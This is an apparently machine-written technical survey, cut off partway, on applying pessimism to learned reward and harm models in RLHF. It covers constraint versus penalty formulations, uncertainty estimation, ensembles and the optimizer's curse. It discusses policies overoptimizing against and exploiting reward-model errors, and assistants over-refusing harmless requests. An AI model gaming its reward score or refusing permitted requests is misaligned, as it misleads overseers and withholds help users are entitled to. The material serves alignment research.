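# Pessimism about reward, harm or both: handling uncertainty in learned objectives

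## Learned reward, learned harm and what pessimism means

Developers of AI systems, especially chat assistants, want outputs that help people and do no harm. They cannot measure either quality directly, so they train models to estimate both. A reward model is a neural network that learns from human or AI judgements to score how helpful or good an output is. A harm model, which technical papers call a cost model, learns in the same way to score how harmful an output is. A training procedure then adjusts the assistant until its replies get high scores from the reward model and low scores from the harm model. The best-known such procedure is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). RLHF researchers call the system being trained a policy, meaning a rule that assigns a probability to each possible reply to a prompt.

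The learned reward and harm scores are both estimates, and either can be wrong. Pessimism replaces an estimate with a less favourable value, by an amount that grows with the estimate's uncertainty. Reward-side pessimism lowers only the reward estimates, harm-side pessimism raises only the harm estimates, and two-sided pessimism does both. A designer can instead choose expected-value treatment, which uses the mean of each estimate and applies any extra weight on harm as an explicit penalty or limit.

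The choice to be pessimistic about reward, harm or both affects which mistakes the system makes. It can over-refuse, by declining a request that would have been harmless to answer or leaving out the substance of the answer, or it can overlook harm, when the harm model scores a harmful output as acceptable. It is easy to reduce one of these mistakes by accepting more of the other, and much of the disagreement about pessimism is about whether a given adjustment improves on that trade-off.

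### From comparisons to scores

The usual training data are comparisons. A labeller reads a prompt and two replies, then picks the more helpful one or, for the harm model, the more harmful one. The Bradley–Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952, turns these choices into numbers. It assumes that every reply y to a prompt x has a hidden score r(x, y), and that the gap between two scores determines how often people prefer one reply to the other:

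P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)).

Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a lead of one point gives 73%, and a lead of two points gives 88%. Developers fit the model by searching for network weights that make the recorded choices as probable as possible, which means minimising the average of −log σ(r(winner) − r(loser)). The loss for a pair is 0.31 if the network ranks it correctly by one point and 1.31 if it ranks it wrongly by one point, so training moves the scores towards the labellers' order. The harm model uses the same loss with "more harmful" in place of "preferred".

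The formula uses only the differences between scores, so adding a constant to every score leaves all the predicted choices unchanged, as *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) points out. This hardly matters for reward, which only has to give a ranking. But a harm score has to be checked against a threshold, and comparisons alone don't determine its zero point.

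### A limit on harm or a price for it

*Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2024) sets out the standard way to join the two models. Labellers first marked each reply safe if it posed no risk in any of 14 categories of harm, and unsafe otherwise. They then ranked pairs of replies twice, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. When the prompt asks how to become a serial killer, a well-organised answer ranks above a refusal for helpfulness but below it for harmlessness. An extra term in the harm model's loss pushes the scores of unsafe replies above zero and those of safe replies below it.

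The objective they wanted was to maximise expected reward while keeping the harm score of every reply to every prompt at or below zero. Reinforcement learning cannot easily guarantee that, so they put the limit on the average instead:

maximise E[r(x, y)] subject to E[c(x, y)] ≤ τ.

Here c is the harm score and τ is the harm limit, the greatest estimated harm the designer allows. Dai and colleagues set τ at 0 in their first round of training and at −3 in the next two. Limiting the average score is weaker than limiting the score of every reply. For example, nine replies at −4 and one at +6 average −3 and so meet the stricter limit, even though the reply at +6 is well inside the unsafe region.

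To solve the problem they used a Lagrange multiplier, a number λ ≥ 0 that folds the limit into the objective:

E[r(x, y)] − λ(E[c(x, y)] − τ).

Training alternates between updating the policy to improve this combined quantity at the current λ and updating λ. λ goes up if average harm exceeds the limit and down if it is below the limit. Over three rounds, the share of replies that labellers flagged as harmful fell from 53.08% to 2.45%. The multiplier does not explain the whole drop, because from the second round on the researchers also attacked their own model and added the successful prompts to the data.

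The alternative is to fix λ in advance and maximise r − λc, where λ is the number of units of reward that one unit of harm cancels. The two forms are closely related. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) considers an idealised problem in which the designer may pick any policy, with a penalty for straying from a reference model. It shows that if some policy keeps expected harm strictly below the limit, solving for the best λ also solves the problem with the limit. Expected harm never rises as λ rises, so a binary search can find the right value. For one small Llama model that value was 0.6; lower values broke the limit and higher ones reduced helpfulness unnecessarily. That result is based on the learned scores. When GPT-4o-mini judged the replies, it found little difference between λ = 0, the calibrated value and a much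 higher one. The researchers attribute this to the judge, whose ratings for helpfulness and harmlessness moved together (a correlation of 0.73, against 0.13 for the learned scores).

Outside the idealised problem the equivalence can fail. Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, a paper that argues for limits over fixed penalties, give a proof with trigonometric functions, but three replies are enough to see why. Let their harm be 0, 2 and 4 and their reward 0, 4 and 10, with a limit of 3. The limit selects the middle reply. No price ever does: it beats the harmless reply only if λ is below 2, and it beats the most harmful reply only if λ is above 3. (A policy that may mix replies at random can do better than the middle one while keeping average harm at 3, which is how the idealised problem avoids the trouble.)

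Ramirez and colleagues also argue that penalty weights weaken accountability. Outsiders can check and contest a limit because it sets a specific level. A penalty weight sets a trade-off, and lowering it relaxes the requirement just as surely as loosening a limit would, but looks like routine tuning. Dai and colleagues provide some experimental evidence against fixed weights, having tested seven from 0.01 to 100. The extreme weights sacrificed one goal to the other, and the moderate weights of 1 and 2 still did worse than the adaptive multiplier.

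Penalizing harm can still be reasonable. Ramirez and colleagues allow that penalties may suit quantities that are soft preferences. A penalty also distinguishes between harm of 2.9 and harm of 0.1, whereas a limit treats them alike once both are under it.

### Where the uncertainty comes from

The "± 0.5" next to a score can stand for quite different things, and what a designer should do about it depends on which.

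Sometimes a reward model has too little data about the kind of input it has to score. If its training set holds thousands of cooking questions and three about dialysis, it has little basis for scoring the next reply about dialysis. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that training the policy can create this problem, because the trained policy may produce replies unlike any in the reward model's data. Labeling more examples of the underrepresented inputs reduces this uncertainty. Researchers often estimate it by training several models for the same task, called an ensemble, and measuring how much they disagree.

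Disagreement among labellers is different, because collecting more labels measures it more exactly but doesn't reduce it. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, examined two public datasets in which several people had judged each pair of replies. Labellers disagreed on about 39% of the pairs in one and 24% in the other. Most disagreements came from vague prompts or differences in taste, such as preferred length or level of detail, and comparatively few came from errors. Some were about harm. For example, when a prompt asked for acceptable ways to physically discipline a pet, labellers disagreed on whether a reply that rejected the idea was better than one that listed methods. Agreement is a little higher when labellers judge helpfulness and safety separately. In the Safe RLHF data, they agreed with one another 69.00% of the time on helpfulness and 66.53% on safety,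 compared with 61.65% when they gave a single overall verdict.

Bradley–Terry scores preserve little information about labeller disagreement. If labellers split 60 to 40 between two replies, the split shows up only as a small gap between the replies' scores, with a best-fitting value of 0.41. Many developers lose even that by training on the majority vote. Zhang and colleagues trained one model on such aggregated labels to predict ratings on a five-point scale. Its ratings for two replies differed by an average of 1.57 points when labellers agreed on the better one, and by 1.34 points when labellers strongly favoured opposite replies.

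An obvious repair is to have the network predict a mean and a standard deviation for each reply. Fang and colleagues prove that comparisons alone cannot determine both, because doubling every mean and standard deviation leaves the predicted choices unchanged. They recover the missing scale by adding two coarse labels per reply, which record whether it meets a low and a high standard of quality. The missing scale matters less for pessimism about reward, because rescaling doesn't change how replies rank by mean minus one standard deviation. But rescaling does change which replies fall under a harm limit, because the limit is a fixed number.

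Finally there is sampling error, which arises when someone estimates an average from finitely many outputs. The limit in Safe RLHF applies to average harm over all prompts and replies, and nobody can score all of them. Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, handle this with a confidence bound, a value that the true quantity is unlikely to exceed (an upper bound) or fall below (a lower bound). Theirs comes from Student's t-test:

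upper bound = sample mean + t × (sample standard deviation)/√m,

where m is the number of sampled replies and t depends on the confidence wanted. Suppose the sampled harm scores average −0.5 with a standard deviation of 4, and the limit is 0. With 100 replies the 95% upper bound is about +0.16, so the policy fails the test. With 400 replies and the same average it is about −0.17, and the policy passes. Computing time is enough to make this uncertainty as small as one likes. What the bound covers, though, is the average of the harm model's scores. If the harm model is wrong about some class of replies, ten thousand more samples will give a very precise estimate of the wrong quantity.

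### The optimizer's curse

Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The optimizer's curse*, showed that if a decision-maker takes estimates at face value and picks the highest, the chosen option will on average be worth less than its estimate, even if the estimates are unbiased. An option can rank first because it is good or because its error happened to be positive, so the chosen option's error tends to be positive.

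When all the options are equally good and the errors are independent draws from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of one, the winner's score is pure error. It averages 0.85 with three options, about 1.5 with ten and about 2.5 with a hundred, and it keeps growing slowly as options are added. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026), a study of best-of-N sampling (draw N replies, keep the one that scores highest), gives √(2 log N) as an upper bound that the average approaches as N grows.

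The optimizer's curse is weaker when options differ in quality, as real ones do. Smith and Winkler (2007), in *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"*, report that with three options the expected disappointment falls from 0.85 to 0.54 when the true values lie one standard deviation apart, and to 0.21 when they lie two apart. The original paper gave the last two figures as 0.22 and 0.05 because of a simulation error. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) gives a general formula for normally distributed scores, in which the overstatement equals (1 − h²) × s × κ. Here s is the spread of the measured scores, κ is the expected maximum of as many standard normal draws as there are options, and h² is the share of the variance in the scores that reflects real differences. If half the variance is real, the top scorer of ten options is overrated by about 0.77s.

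Harm scores have the opposite problem, because a harm limit favors replies whose harm is underestimated. The same paper analyzes how a bad candidate passes a filter, and its arithmetic also applies to a harm limit. Suppose a reply's true harm is above the limit by one standard deviation of the harm model's error. Its estimate falls below the limit about 16% of the time, and in those cases the estimate is too low by 1.53 standard deviations on average, even though the harm model is unbiased. So a policy that searches widely for high reward under a harm limit will tend to find replies with both overestimated reward and underestimated harm.

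High accuracy does not rule this out. *Safe RLHF* reports that its unified reward model matched human rankings on 73.95% of test pairs and its harm model on 70.44%, but those are averages over ordinary replies. *Beating the Winner's Curse via Inference-Aware Policy Optimization* (2025) notes that optimization can exploit a model's errors even when the model is highly accurate on its training data. In RLHF, the extreme case is called overoptimization, which means optimizing a policy so hard against a learned score that the score rises while true quality falls.

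Smith and Winkler's remedy is a Bayesian correction that combines each estimate with a prior expectation. This pulls noisy estimates towards the average and barely changes precise ones. Like pessimism, it lowers a reply's reward score when that score is high and noisy. When the score is low and noisy, the Bayesian correction raises it, while pessimism lowers it further. A designer whose mean estimates already include a sound Bayesian correction has dealt with the optimizer's curse and needs another reason to add pessimism.

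### Five replies to one request

This example, with invented numbers, shows how much the choice of reply depends on whether pessimism is applied to reward, harm or both. A user asks about coming off a sleeping medicine, and the system must pick one of five candidate replies. The harm limit is 3, and for simplicity it applies to each reply separately, as in the objective that Dai and colleagues started from. The last two columns move each score by one standard deviation in the unfavourable direction.

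| Reply | Reward | Harm | Reward, lowered | Harm, raised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | 1.0 ± 0.1 | 0.2 ± 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| General advice | 4.0 ± 0.3 | 1.5 ± 0.4 | 3.7 | 1.9 |
| Long, flattering answer | 5.0 ± 2.0 | 1.0 ± 0.4 | 3.0 | 1.4 |
| Specific answer | 7.0 ± 0.5 | 2.4 ± 0.8 | 6.5 | 3.2 |
| Oddly formatted answer | 8.0 ± 2.5 | 2.2 ± 1.5 | 5.5 | 3.7 |

If we use expected values, all five replies are below the limit, and the oddly formatted answer wins with a reward of 8.0. It also has the largest uncertainty on both scores, so the optimizer's curse is a reason to be suspicious of it. If the errors are normally distributed, there is a 30% chance that its true harm exceeds 3.

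Reward-side pessimism doesn't change the harm estimates, so all five replies remain available. The odd format's reward drops to 5.5, and the specific answer wins with 6.5. Harm-side pessimism raises the harm estimates to 3.2 for the specific answer and 3.7 for the odd format, which rules both out. The long, flattering answer then wins because it has the highest unadjusted reward of the remaining three, although its score of 5.0 is very uncertain. Two-sided pessimism rules out the same two replies and also lowers the flattering answer's reward to 3.0, so general advice wins with 3.7.

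Harm-side pessimism changes which replies are permitted, while reward-side pessimism changes how the permitted replies are ranked. A designer who is pessimistic only about harm can still choose a reply that the reward model overrates, and one who is pessimistic only about reward will permit the specific answer, despite its 23% chance of being over the limit. Whether any of the four choices is a mistake depends on the true values, which the designer does not know. If the specific answer is harmless, the designer who used harm-side pessimism has withheld the most useful safe reply, and if it is harmful, the one who used only reward-side pessimism has missed a harm.

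The division is this clean only in the limit form. When harm is instead multiplied by λ and subtracted from reward, both adjustments affect the ranking. At λ = 1, for instance, the oddly formatted answer still ranks first after the harm scores are raised by one deviation, because its reward of 8.0 outweighs its harm of 3.7.

The size of the adjustment also affects which reply the system chooses. At four standard deviations, two-sided pessimism raises the estimated harm of general advice to 3.1, just over the limit. The flattering answer is still within the limit at 2.6, but its reward has fallen to −3.0, so the system refuses. With harm-side pessimism alone, the system would still give the flattering answer at four deviations and would refuse only above five. With reward-side pessimism alone, it would choose the specific answer up to fifteen. Under every form of pessimism, a large enough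 adjustment leads to refusal, because the refusal's standard deviations are only 0.1 and the adjustment affects it much less than the other replies.

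## The case for pessimism about reward

Training moves a policy towards the replies with the highest reward scores. If the reward model overrates a kind of reply, the policy learns to produce more of it, so the error matters more as training goes on. Underrating a kind of reply only leads the policy to produce less of it. Advocates of reward-side pessimism conclude that overestimated reward is the main error to guard against. Xu, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF*, argue that any dataset of comparisons is limited, so developers should allow for a policy being worse than its score suggests. They also warn that too much pessimism makes training miss good policies.

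Training with a harm limit puts less pressure on the harm score than on the reward, because a reply that meets the limit gains nothing from a lower harm score. Reward has no such cutoff, so every extra point of overestimated reward makes training more likely to favor that reply. *From Curiosity to Caution* also argues that developers can collect examples of good replies but can't list every trick that fools a reward model. A rule that lowers the reward for anything unfamiliar can cover tricks nobody has thought of.

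### Learning from a fixed dataset

Much of the mathematics comes from offline reinforcement learning, which learns from a fixed dataset. *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Levine, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) describes a setting in which an earlier policy generates the data once and the learner can't try anything out until training is over. Hospital records, for example, show how patients did under the treatments their doctors chose, and an estimate for a rarely used treatment rests on a handful of cases. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the learner tends to correct an overestimate because it tries the overrated action and gets a poor result. An offline learner never gets that correction. RLHF is in a similar position whenever developers collect all the comparisons before they train the policy.

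*Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (Jiang and Xie, 2025) uses an example with three options to show why a lower confidence bound helps. The numbers below are invented but follow the pattern of that example.

| Option | True value | Estimate | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.0 | 6.5 | 5.0 to 8.0 |
| 2 | 2.0 | 8.0 | 1.0 to 15.0 |
| 3 | 6.0 | 5.9 | 5.4 to 6.4 |

Picking the highest estimate means taking option 2, which is 5 points worse than the best option. Picking the highest lower bound means taking option 3, which is only 1 point worse. Write R for the true value of an option, L for its lower bound, a* for the best option and â for the one with the highest lower bound. As long as every interval contains the true value,

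R(a*) − R(â) ≤ R(a*) − L(â) ≤ R(a*) − L(a*).

The first step holds because the chosen option is worth at least its lower bound, and the second because no option has a higher lower bound than the chosen one. The loss is therefore at most the amount by which the lower bound understates the best option's value, here 7.0 − 5.0 = 2.0. Option 2's interval could be a hundred times wider without weakening this guarantee. Without pessimism, the guarantee depends on the worst error among all the options. If the data provide little information about the best option, the same argument works with any other good option in its place.

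The benefit is larger when the options are whole policies. Jiang and Xie's error bounds grow with √(C/n), where n is the number of data points and C measures how poorly the data cover a policy's behaviour (C = 1 is a perfect match). Without pessimism, C has to be the value for the worst-covered policy, whereas with pessimism it only has to be small for one good policy. In a task with two choices at each of 20 steps, where every sequence of choices leads to a different outcome, the worst-covered policy has a C of at least 2²⁰, or about a million, whatever data one collects. A language model that writes a reply token by token has far more choices at each step.

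The guarantee covers only the chosen option's worst-case value, but a designer might also care about regret, the shortfall from the best available choice. Suppose option A is worth between 4 and 6 and option B between 3 and 7. The lower-bound rule picks A, which risks a regret of 3 because B might be worth 7 while A is worth 4. Choosing B carries the same risk, and tossing a coin limits the expected regret to 1.5. Jiang and Xie use a similar example to show that minimizing regret can lead to a different policy. The difference matters for assistants because a needless refusal has a predictable value but high regret, since the user misses a better answer.

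### Conservative Q-Learning

When a task has many steps, an offline learner usually estimates Q-values. The Q-value of an action in a given situation is the total future reward from taking that action and then following the policy. The learner estimates it as the immediate reward plus the Q-value of the policy's next action. If the dataset never contains that next action, its Q-value is a guess. Training copies the guess back into the values of earlier actions, so one overestimate can spread through the whole table of values.

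*Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2020) adds a term to the training loss to stop this. In simplified form, the learner minimizes

α × (average Q-value of the policy's actions − average Q-value of the dataset's actions) + prediction error,

where α sets the strength of the pessimism. The first average pushes down the values of actions the policy favours, and the second pushes up the values of actions in the data. An action that is common in both gets two pushes that roughly cancel, and recorded outcomes keep its value realistic. An action absent from the data gets only the downward push. The method doesn't need an explicit estimate of uncertainty, because absence from the data takes its place.

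With the downward push alone, the learned value is a lower bound on the true value for every action. Adding the upward push makes the bound less severe, but it is then guaranteed only for the policy's average value.

The markdown depends on how far the policy departs from the data. *Reducing Conservativeness Oriented Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021) gives it, without approximation error, as the Pearson χ² divergence, which is the sum over actions of (data frequency − policy frequency)²/(data frequency). For a policy that always takes one action, the markdown is 1/p − 1, where p is that action's share of the data. It is 0.11 if the action makes up 90% of the data, 1 if it makes up half, and 9 if it makes up a tenth. A good action therefore gets a large markdown if earlier policies seldom took it.

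The same paper ran Conservative Q-Learning on two simulated robots with datasets that mixed expert and random behaviour. Performance fell as the share of random behaviour rose. Some of that fall may reflect having less expert data, but the formula also predicts the pattern, because expert actions are rare in mostly random data.

### Ensembles of reward models

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, brought pessimism to language models by training several reward models instead of one. They compared three ways to combine the scores R₁, …, R_k that an ensemble of k models gives a reply:

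- mean: μ = (R₁ + … + R_k)/k
- worst case: min(R₁, …, R_k)
- uncertainty-weighted: μ − λ′σ²

Here σ² is the variance of the k scores, and λ′ sets the strength of the penalty. (It has nothing to do with λ, the price of harm.)

Suppose four of five models score a reply at 6 and the fifth scores it at 1, while all five score a plainer reply at 4. The first reply has a mean of 5 and a variance of 4, so it wins under the mean rule. The worst-case rule gives it 1, and the uncertainty-weighted rule with λ′ = 0.5 gives it 3, so the plainer reply wins under both rules. This is the right outcome if the first reply has a flaw that only the fifth model penalizes, but the wrong one if the fifth model is mistaken.

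To test the rules, Coste and colleagues treated the scores of a "gold" reward model with 7 billion parameters as the true quality of replies, because human ratings were too expensive. They trained smaller reward models, with 7 million to 1.3 billion parameters, on comparisons labelled by the gold model. In one condition they also flipped 25% of the labels to imitate disagreement among human labellers. Each standard ensemble had five models that differed only in their random seeds. They then optimized a language model with 1.4 billion parameters against the ensemble and tracked the gold score.

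When best-of-n sampling chose from up to 12,500 replies per prompt, ensembles raised the final gold score about 30% above a single reward model's with clean labels and about 75% above it with noisy ones. With noisy labels, the mean rule still led to overoptimization, but the two pessimistic rules did not.

The researchers also used proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard RLHF algorithm. PPO usually includes a KL penalty, which lowers the reward as the policy moves away from its starting model. Without this penalty, the pessimistic rules reduced overoptimization but did not stop it. Adding the penalty with a coefficient of 0.01 stopped it without a notable loss of performance. With a single reward model, stopping overoptimization required a coefficient of 0.2, which reduced performance.

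These models were small by today's standards, and the ground truth itself came from a reward model. The five models in each ensemble shared training data and a pretrained starting point, and no method of combining their scores can reveal an error they all make.

### One formula for the three rules

Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, show that all three rules are limits or approximations of a single formula. Start with a probability distribution p over a reply's reward, such as the spread of scores in an ensemble. Then imagine an adversary who can replace p with a less favourable distribution q, but pays a price for departing from p. The pessimistic reward is the lowest total the adversary can reach:

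minimum over q of E_q[r] + β KL(q‖p).

KL(q‖p), the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average of log(q/p) under q. It is zero when the two distributions are the same and grows as they become more different. The number β sets the strength of the penalty for departing from p.

The adversary's best choice is proportional to p(r) × exp(−r/β), which moves probability towards low rewards. Let Z = E_p[exp(−r/β)] be the constant that makes these probabilities sum to one. Then log(q/p) = −r/β − log Z, so the second term of the total equals −E_q[r] − β log Z. The two E_q[r] terms cancel and leave

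pessimistic reward = −β log E_p[exp(−r/β)].

If β is very large, the penalty stops the adversary from changing the probabilities, and the formula gives the mean. If β is close to zero, there is almost no penalty, so the adversary moves all the probability to the lowest score and the formula gives the worst case. If r is normally distributed with mean μ and variance σ², then E_p[exp(−r/β)] equals exp(−μ/β + σ²/(2β²)). The pessimistic reward is therefore exactly μ − σ²/(2β), which is the uncertainty-weighted rule with λ′ = 1/(2β).

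For the reply with scores of 6, 6, 6, 6 and 1, the formula and its normal approximation give:

| β | Full formula | μ − σ²/(2β) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4.78 | 4.80 |
| 1 | 2.58 | 3.00 |
| 0.1 | 1.16 | −15.00 |

At the smallest β, the approximation is far below the lowest score any model gave. Hahami and colleagues point out that no distribution over the ensemble's scores could justify such a value.

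Hahami and colleagues suggest setting β to the coefficient of the KL penalty, so that developers no longer have to tune λ′. This fits the earlier experiments poorly, because a coefficient of 0.01, which worked well for Coste and colleagues in PPO, would imply λ′ = 50, while their best value for best-of-n sampling was 0.5. Hahami and colleagues accept that the two uses of β play different roles and need not match, and they suggest that a tuned λ′ may be compensating for badly calibrated variances. The variance estimates are also imprecise. With five models, the estimate of σ² has a relative error of about 71%.

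A second derivation in the same paper reaches the opposite conclusion about uncertainty. It treats policy training as Bayesian inference, in which a reply with reward r succeeds with a probability proportional to exp(r/β). Averaging over the possible values of r gives an effective reward of

β log E_p[exp(r/β)],

which is μ + σ²/(2β) for a normal distribution. Uncertainty now raises the score. At β = 1 the reply with one dissenting model gets 5.78, above its mean of 5, where the pessimistic formula gave it 2.58. This happens because the exponential gives more weight to a chance of very high reward than to an equal chance of very low reward.

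Uncertainty about reward isn't enough to justify pessimism. The penalty for uncertainty comes from assuming an adversary, so an advocate of pessimism has to say what acts as the adversary in real training. The best candidate is the optimizer, because it tends to select replies whose scores are too high (the optimizer's curse). This is a good reason for pessimism when the search is wide, but a weaker one when the policy stays close to its starting point.

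### Penalizing unfamiliar replies

Later methods differ in how they measure uncertainty. *Probabilistic Uncertain Reward Model* (2025) describes a reward model that outputs a distribution of scores for each reply instead of a single score. During training, the method calculates an uncertainty penalty by comparing each new distribution with those of recent replies, then subtracts the penalty from the reward.

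*From Curiosity to Caution* uses only one ordinary reward model. It trains a second network to predict the reward model's internal features on typical replies from the language model. This network predicts well on replies like those it trained on and badly on unusual ones. The penalty is its squared error times a constant. The paper proves that, in a simplified linear model, the advantage over plain best-of-N grows at least as fast as √(log N), the same rate at which the optimizer's curse grows when all options are equally good.

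The method was tested on three sets of reasoning problems. The second network was trained only on replies to problems from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics questions. The table shows the percentage of correct answers at the best N and at N = 512.

| Problems | Reward model alone | Reward model with penalty | Penalty alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 79.3, falling to 71.5 | 82.6, falling to 81.1 | 81.3, falling to 80.3 |
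| MATH-500 | 11.5, falling to 8.5 | 12.3, falling to 10.1 | 13.6, falling to 11.9 |
| BigBench-Hard | 17.3, falling to 1.7 | 18.5, falling to 11.0 | 22.9, falling to 22.1 |

The penalty removed most of the decline on GSM8K. On the two harder sets, using the penalty alone to pick the most typical reply, without the reward model, worked best. That is strong evidence that this reward model was unreliable on those problems, but weaker evidence for combining a reward score with a penalty, since the combination did worse than the penalty alone.

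In one case, the reward model ranked a long, wrong answer first out of 1,000, and the penalty moved it to 996th. For another question, the penalty raised a short, correct answer from 976th to first. But the wrong answer had also ignored the required format, so the penalty partly detects formatting. The second network also has to be fairly poor at predicting features. Larger versions predicted them more accurately but led to worse choices, because they could also predict the features of unusual replies.

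### Training the reward model to be pessimistic

Xu and colleagues build the pessimism into the reward model. They start with an ordinary reward model, use best-of-n sampling to pick the replies it scores highest, and then fine-tune it on a loss with two parts. The first part is how much higher the model scores those replies than replies from a reference policy, so reducing it lowers the scores of whatever replies the optimization currently favours. The second part is how badly the model predicts the human comparisons, and it stops the model from lowering scores that the comparisons support. They repeat this with newly picked replies at each step.

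On a summarization task with 64 samples per prompt, replacing the ordinary reward model with a pessimistic one raised the share of summaries that a judge model preferred to human-written ones from 32.0% to 39.2%. The difference was much larger with PPO and no KL penalty, where the win rate was 7.2% with the ordinary reward model and 40.8% with the pessimistic one. However, the ordinary reward model reached 40.2% with PPO's usual KL penalty, so on this task the pessimistic reward model was mainly a substitute for the penalty. Using both gave 36.0%, which suggests that they prevent much the same errors and are too conservative when combined.

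The pessimistic model let the policy move much further from its starting point (a KL divergence of 114.0, against 9.2 for ordinary PPO with the penalty) without the collapse that usually follows. This could be valuable where the best replies are far from what the initial model writes. The gain was clearer on a second task, writing positive film reviews, where the policy scored 98.3% of the maximum, against 91.8% for ordinary PPO.

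### Moving less where the reward is noisy

Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2025), in *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment*, leave the reward estimates as they are and make the KL penalty proportional to the estimates' variance. The policy can change freely where the reward models agree, but has to stay near its starting point where they disagree. The researchers study risk, defined as the probability that training makes the policy worse than it was at the start.

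They trained GPT-2, an early language model, 80 times with ordinary PPO and 80 times with the variance-aware version, using ten reward models. Risk fell from 29% with ordinary PPO to 5% with the variance-aware version. Average reward was 0.31 and 0.34 respectively, which was not a statistically significant difference. Risk also fell in six further comparisons, from 36% to 7% in one but only from 48% to 41% in another. In those six, language models supplied a range of scores for each reply and the researchers defined the true reward as the middle of that range, so these comparisons test what the method can do when the uncertainty estimates are right.

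In *Risk-Aware Alignment Must Incorporate Reward Uncertainty*, the same researchers, Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan, compare a related method with the uncertainty-weighted rule. The method subtracts a baseline from each reply's reward and divides the result by the reward's variance. They trained a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters and a Pythia model with 1.4 billion, and varied how far each policy could move from its starting point. The table shows the risk at the smallest and largest distances.

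| Model and distance allowed | Ordinary PPO | Variance subtracted | Reward divided by variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia, smallest | 15.5% | 15.7% | 14.8% |
| Pythia, largest | 37.8% | 37.2% | 24.7% |
| Qwen, smallest | 27.7% | 26.7% | 7.0% |
| Qwen, largest | 64.3% | 62.3% | 4.7% |

Subtracting the variance with λ′ = 0.1 made almost no difference, and a stronger penalty may not have helped. In a simulated choice among 100 options, raising λ′ to 1 increased the risk of ending up worse off from about 20% to 33%. Coste and colleagues measured the average score after heavy optimization, not this risk, so the result doesn't directly contradict theirs. But subtracting variance can fail to protect against ending up worse off, which is the outcome a cautious developer most wants to avoid.

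Dividing by variance isn't strictly pessimistic. Suppose the baseline for a prompt is 3 and two replies have rewards of 5 and 1, each with a variance of 4. Their scores are (5 − 3)/4 = 0.5 and (1 − 3)/4 = −0.5. With a variance of 1, the scores would be 2 and −2. Higher variance therefore lowers the high score and raises the low one, as in Smith and Winkler's Bayesian correction, whereas subtraction would lower both. So the method that reduced risk the most accounts for reward uncertainty without always counting it against a reply.

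### Harm and refusals

Pessimism about reward doesn't reliably protect a separate limit on harm from errors in the harm model. It can help by accident, because both models may be inaccurate on a strange reply, and lowering that reply's reward makes the policy less likely to choose it. But it can't help when a reply resembles the reward model's training data and the harm model underestimates its harm, as with a fluent, well-organized answer that gives a dangerous dose. Such a reply keeps its high reward while less familiar replies are marked down, so pessimism about reward may even make the policy more likely to choose it.

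The position is stronger when a developer trains one reward model on overall preferences, so that a single score covers both helpfulness and harm. Uncertainty about harm is then part of the uncertainty about the score, and lowering uncertain scores offers some protection against both kinds of error. But the penalty treats an unusual good answer the same way as an unusual bad one. Suppose the reward model scores a standard refusal at 2.0 with a standard deviation of 0.1, and a correct answer to a rare medical question at 4.0 with a standard deviation of 1.5. Under the uncertainty-weighted rule, the answer scores higher than the refusal only if λ′ is below about 0.89.

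Whether this happens in practice depends on whether reward models agree more about refusals than about answers. They plausibly do, since refusals tend to use similar wording and the training data contains many near-copies of them. In *Risk-Aware Alignment Must Incorporate Reward Uncertainty*, ten reward models' scores for preferred replies varied most on safety prompts, with an average variance of 5.56, compared with 4.22 for ordinary chat. But a penalty affects the policy's choice only if it differs between replies to the same prompt. The models disagreed less about the gap between the preferred and rejected replies on safety prompts (1.56) than on chat (2.37). These averages don't separate refusals from answers, so they don't settle the question.

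The experiments on pessimism also don't show whether a policy has become more likely to refuse. Coste and colleagues measured gold scores, Xu and colleagues measured the quality of summaries and film reviews, and Banerjee and colleagues concentrated on the risk of a worse policy. *From Curiosity to Caution* says its results should carry over to safety tasks, but it tested only reasoning problems.

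*Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* (2026) does measure refusals, but it tests a different remedy: rewarding a small reasoning model for exploring potentially harmful lines of thought before answering, and for ending with a safe answer. The model had the lowest over-refusal rate among a wide range of models, without becoming less safe. This is some reason to suspect that discouraging unfamiliar outputs would make over-refusal worse, though the exploration was in the model's reasoning, not its final replies. A direct test would train the same policy with and without a penalty for uncertain reward, and count how often each version refuses harmless requests that resemble harmful ones.

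## The case for pessimism about harm

Advocates of pessimism about harm accept that reward estimates can be wrong, but they think errors in harm estimates do more damage. They argue that a reward model only has to rank replies correctly, while a harm estimate has to fall on the right side of a fixed limit. They also argue that training to reduce a noisy harm estimate makes that estimate too low, and that some harms cannot be undone. If all three claims are true, a designer should raise uncertain harm estimates and can leave the reward estimates as they are.

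### Ranking replies and meeting a limit

The first premise comes from Wu, Tang and colleagues (2024), who point out in *Off-Policy Primal-Dual Safe Reinforcement Learning* that a reward estimate far from the truth can still improve a policy if it ranks the options correctly. A harm estimate has less room for error, because training compares it with an absolute threshold. Suppose three replies have true rewards of 2, 4 and 6 and true harms of 1.0, 2.5 and 3.5, and the harm limit is 3. The second reply is the best one permitted. If the reward model overestimates every reply's reward by ten points, the system still chooses the second reply. If the harm model underestimates every reply's harm by one point, the third reply's estimated harm is 2.5, which is under the limit, so the system chooses the third reply instead.

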